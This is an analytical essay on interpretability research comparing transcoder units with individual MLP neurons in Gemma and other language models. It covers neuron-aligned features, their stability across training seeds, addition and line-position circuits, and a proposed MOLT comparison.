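One study used a neuron graph to examine how Gemma 3 27B expresses distress when a user keeps rejecting its answers to impossible puzzles. A language model filtered the candidates, which left 41 neurons that seemed related to apology or distress. Multiplying these neurons' output vectors by −4 reduced the share of conversations rated at least 5 out of 10 for distress from 66 to 31 percent. Scores on two general benchmarks stayed the same. This shows that a neuron graph can identify useful intervention targets, but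 a transcoder graph might have found equally good ones.

### Transcoder units that copy neurons

When Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder graphs with neuron graphs, they noticed that many nodes seemed to have the same function. They call a transcoder unit a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors align with the input and output directions, respectively, of the same neuron, both with a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7. These thresholds are far above chance, since in the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B's residual stream, a random direction's best match among 20,480 others would have a cosine similarity of about 0.09.

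The table gives the share of neuron features two thirds of the way through each Gemma 3 model, with a threshold of 0.6:

| Model | Share of the transcoder's units | Share of its activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Neuron features are a minority of the units in these transcoders, but on average they fire more than ten times as often as the others. Their shares of units and activations depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, they account for 43 to 55 percent of activations, averaged over the second half of each model. Their share of units rises with model size because larger models have more neurons while the transcoders' width stays the same.

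Ye and colleagues had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In Gemma 2 2B, 66 percent of transcoder units had output vectors with a similarity below 0.3 to every neuron's, and only 3.2 percent had a similarity above 0.9 to any neuron's. But they counted all units equally, including the many that rarely fire. Both results fit a transcoder that copies frequently firing neurons and uses its remaining units for something else.

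The Jacobian test suggests that this remainder is not very faithful. On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 with the original layer's. Keeping only the neuron features gave the same similarity, while keeping only the other units gave about 0.05. In late layers, the pruned neurons, which require no training, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders.

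The test favors neuron features, because the original Jacobian is a sum of contributions from neurons. But a unit that correctly combined many neurons should still match their joint effect, and most of the other units evidently don't. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only very small changes to the input, so some of these units might still respond correctly to larger ones.

### Agreement across training seeds

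If a transcoder unit reflects something real in the layer, it should appear again when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random start. They counted a unit as recurring if its encoder and decoder both had a similarity above 0.7 to those of a unit in the other transcoder. The table shows the results for transcoders with about 262,000 units. JumpReLU, the activation function in the table's last row, keeps an activation only if it exceeds a learned threshold.

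| Type of transcoder | Neuron features | Recurring units |
|---|---|---|
| Top-$k$ | 14,000 | 21,000 |
| Top-$k$, different training code | 14,000 | 28,000 |
| JumpReLU | 13,000 | 67,000 |

For the first type of dictionary, more than half of the recurring units were neuron features at most widths. Even with a million units, only about 22,000 recurred, close to the number you get by splitting the layer's neurons by sign. This is strong evidence that widening this type of dictionary mostly adds arbitrary units.

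The JumpReLU transcoder is evidence against the paper's broader claim that only neuron features are stable, because at least four fifths of its recurring units were not neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge these units but did not study them. The Gemma Scope transcoders also use JumpReLU, so the units that failed the Jacobian test may include many that would recur.

The units a transcoder learns also depend on where training starts. In the top-$k$ transcoders, the encoders of units other than neuron features stayed fairly close to their random initial values, with a median similarity of 0.48. Starting the encoders at neuron directions instead raised the share of units with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron from 11 to 92 percent. With 32 active units, FVU rose only from 0.195 to 0.209, and KL divergence fell from 1.29 to 1.16. Two very different dictionaries can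 thus reproduce the layer about equally well, so the training objective has little influence on which units a researcher studies.

### Line positions and addition

Earlier work offers two more specific tests. The first is counting the characters in a line, which Claude 3.5 Haiku does with features that each respond to a range of positions. In layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found eight transcoder units with clear peaks at particular positions. Seven of them each followed the response of a single neuron, and most of those were neuron features by the usual definition. At least in this layer, the network's own neurons divide the positions into ranges, so the division isn't purely an artefact of the transcoder. The evidence is thin, though. A looser search across all layers found 142 units with a peak, of which only 27 were neuron features.

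The second computation is addition in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, where Feucht and colleagues had traced the sum to 28 neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the 87 units of a public transcoder that write to the same subspace. Of these, 63 closely matched neurons and 24 did not.

| Intervention | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| Remove the 63 neuron-like units | 75.2% |
| Remove all 87 units | 30.6% |
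| Set the 28 neurons to zero | 23.6% |

According to the paper's main text, removing the neuron features lowers accuracy to 30.6 percent, but the appendix shows that this drop requires removing all 87 units. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 units that are not neuron features as artefacts of incomplete training, because removing them alone had no noticeable effect. But removing them along with the other 63 lowered accuracy by 44.6 percentage points more than removing the 63 alone. The model may work better without either group than without both. These results support the claim that neuron features matter for addition, but not that the other units are irrelevant.

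### Concepts that neurons miss

Transcoders have a clear advantage over neurons on word pairs such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 of these pairs in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. For each pair, they found the transcoder unit and the neuron that best predicted its presence, then checked whether the text that activated each one most strongly contained the pair. It did for 75.6 percent of pairs with transcoder units and for none with neurons.

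Ordinary probes barely show this difference. A classifier using eight neurons detected the pairs with an AUC of at least 0.98, even though none of the neurons was specific to them. This is a reason to give less weight to another of the paper's results, that neurons matched or beat transcoders as probes for 113 properties of text.

The advantage depends on how researchers train the transcoder. For Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7 percent with a Matryoshka transcoder but only 2.6 percent with a plain top-$k$ one. It also depends on the number of neurons. The neurons of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with 90,112 neurons per layer in its selectable experts, reached 20.1 percent. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) likewise finds that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are much less polysemantic than those in ordinary models. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse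 Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports that Tigges and colleagues found evidence of sparse neuron computation in another such model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

Shabalin and Piotrowski see preliminary evidence that transcoders can also separate the meanings of truly polysemantic neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words like "ted" and "teddy". A transcoder had units whose strongest examples contained only the word "red". The decoder of one unit had a similarity of 0.85 to a weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron.

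Transcoders seem to add the most in early layers. In the first third of the layers, neuron features made up at most a third of the nodes in attribution graphs, while in the last third they made up at least 40 percent for all but one transcoder. Early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would give a transcoder more meanings to separate.

### The comparison that is missing

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested transcoders and a few SAEs, but no MOLTs. Lindsey and colleagues compared MOLTs with transcoders but not with neurons. Oldfield and colleagues used transcoders and skip transcoders as the baselines for MxDs. Both MOLTs and pruned neurons match the original Jacobian better than transcoders do, so beating a transcoder on that measure doesn't show that a MOLT improves on the neurons it replaces.

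Layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B would be a good place for a direct comparison, because results for neurons and transcoders already exist. Researchers would train MOLTs on it and give every surrogate the same linear correction with the same objective. They would then compare the surrogates on reconstruction error, KL divergence, the Jacobian, and responses to large perturbations.

A comparison at equal L0 would again favour the MOLT. The ten active transforms in the earlier example have as many parameters as about 793 gated neurons, nearly 8 percent of the layer. A baseline with that many neurons would probably be much more accurate than one with ten. The comparison should therefore cover a range of neuron counts, including some far larger than the number of active transforms.

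A second pair of training runs would show whether the same transforms recur. One would have to compare the products $U_tV_t$ rather than the factors, because replacing $U_t$ with $U_tR$ and $V_t$ with $R^{-1}V_t$, for any invertible matrix $R$, leaves the transform unchanged. The gate vectors would also have to match.

Researchers could then check whether each recurring transform corresponds to a group of neurons that have similar gate vectors and together compute the transform's matrix. If it does, the transform summarises a real group that a list of separate neurons would not show. If not, the transform could still describe an operation spread across many neurons, or it could be an artefact of training. To test whether the summary helps, researchers could give people either the transform or the list of neurons and ask them to predict the layer's output on new inputs.
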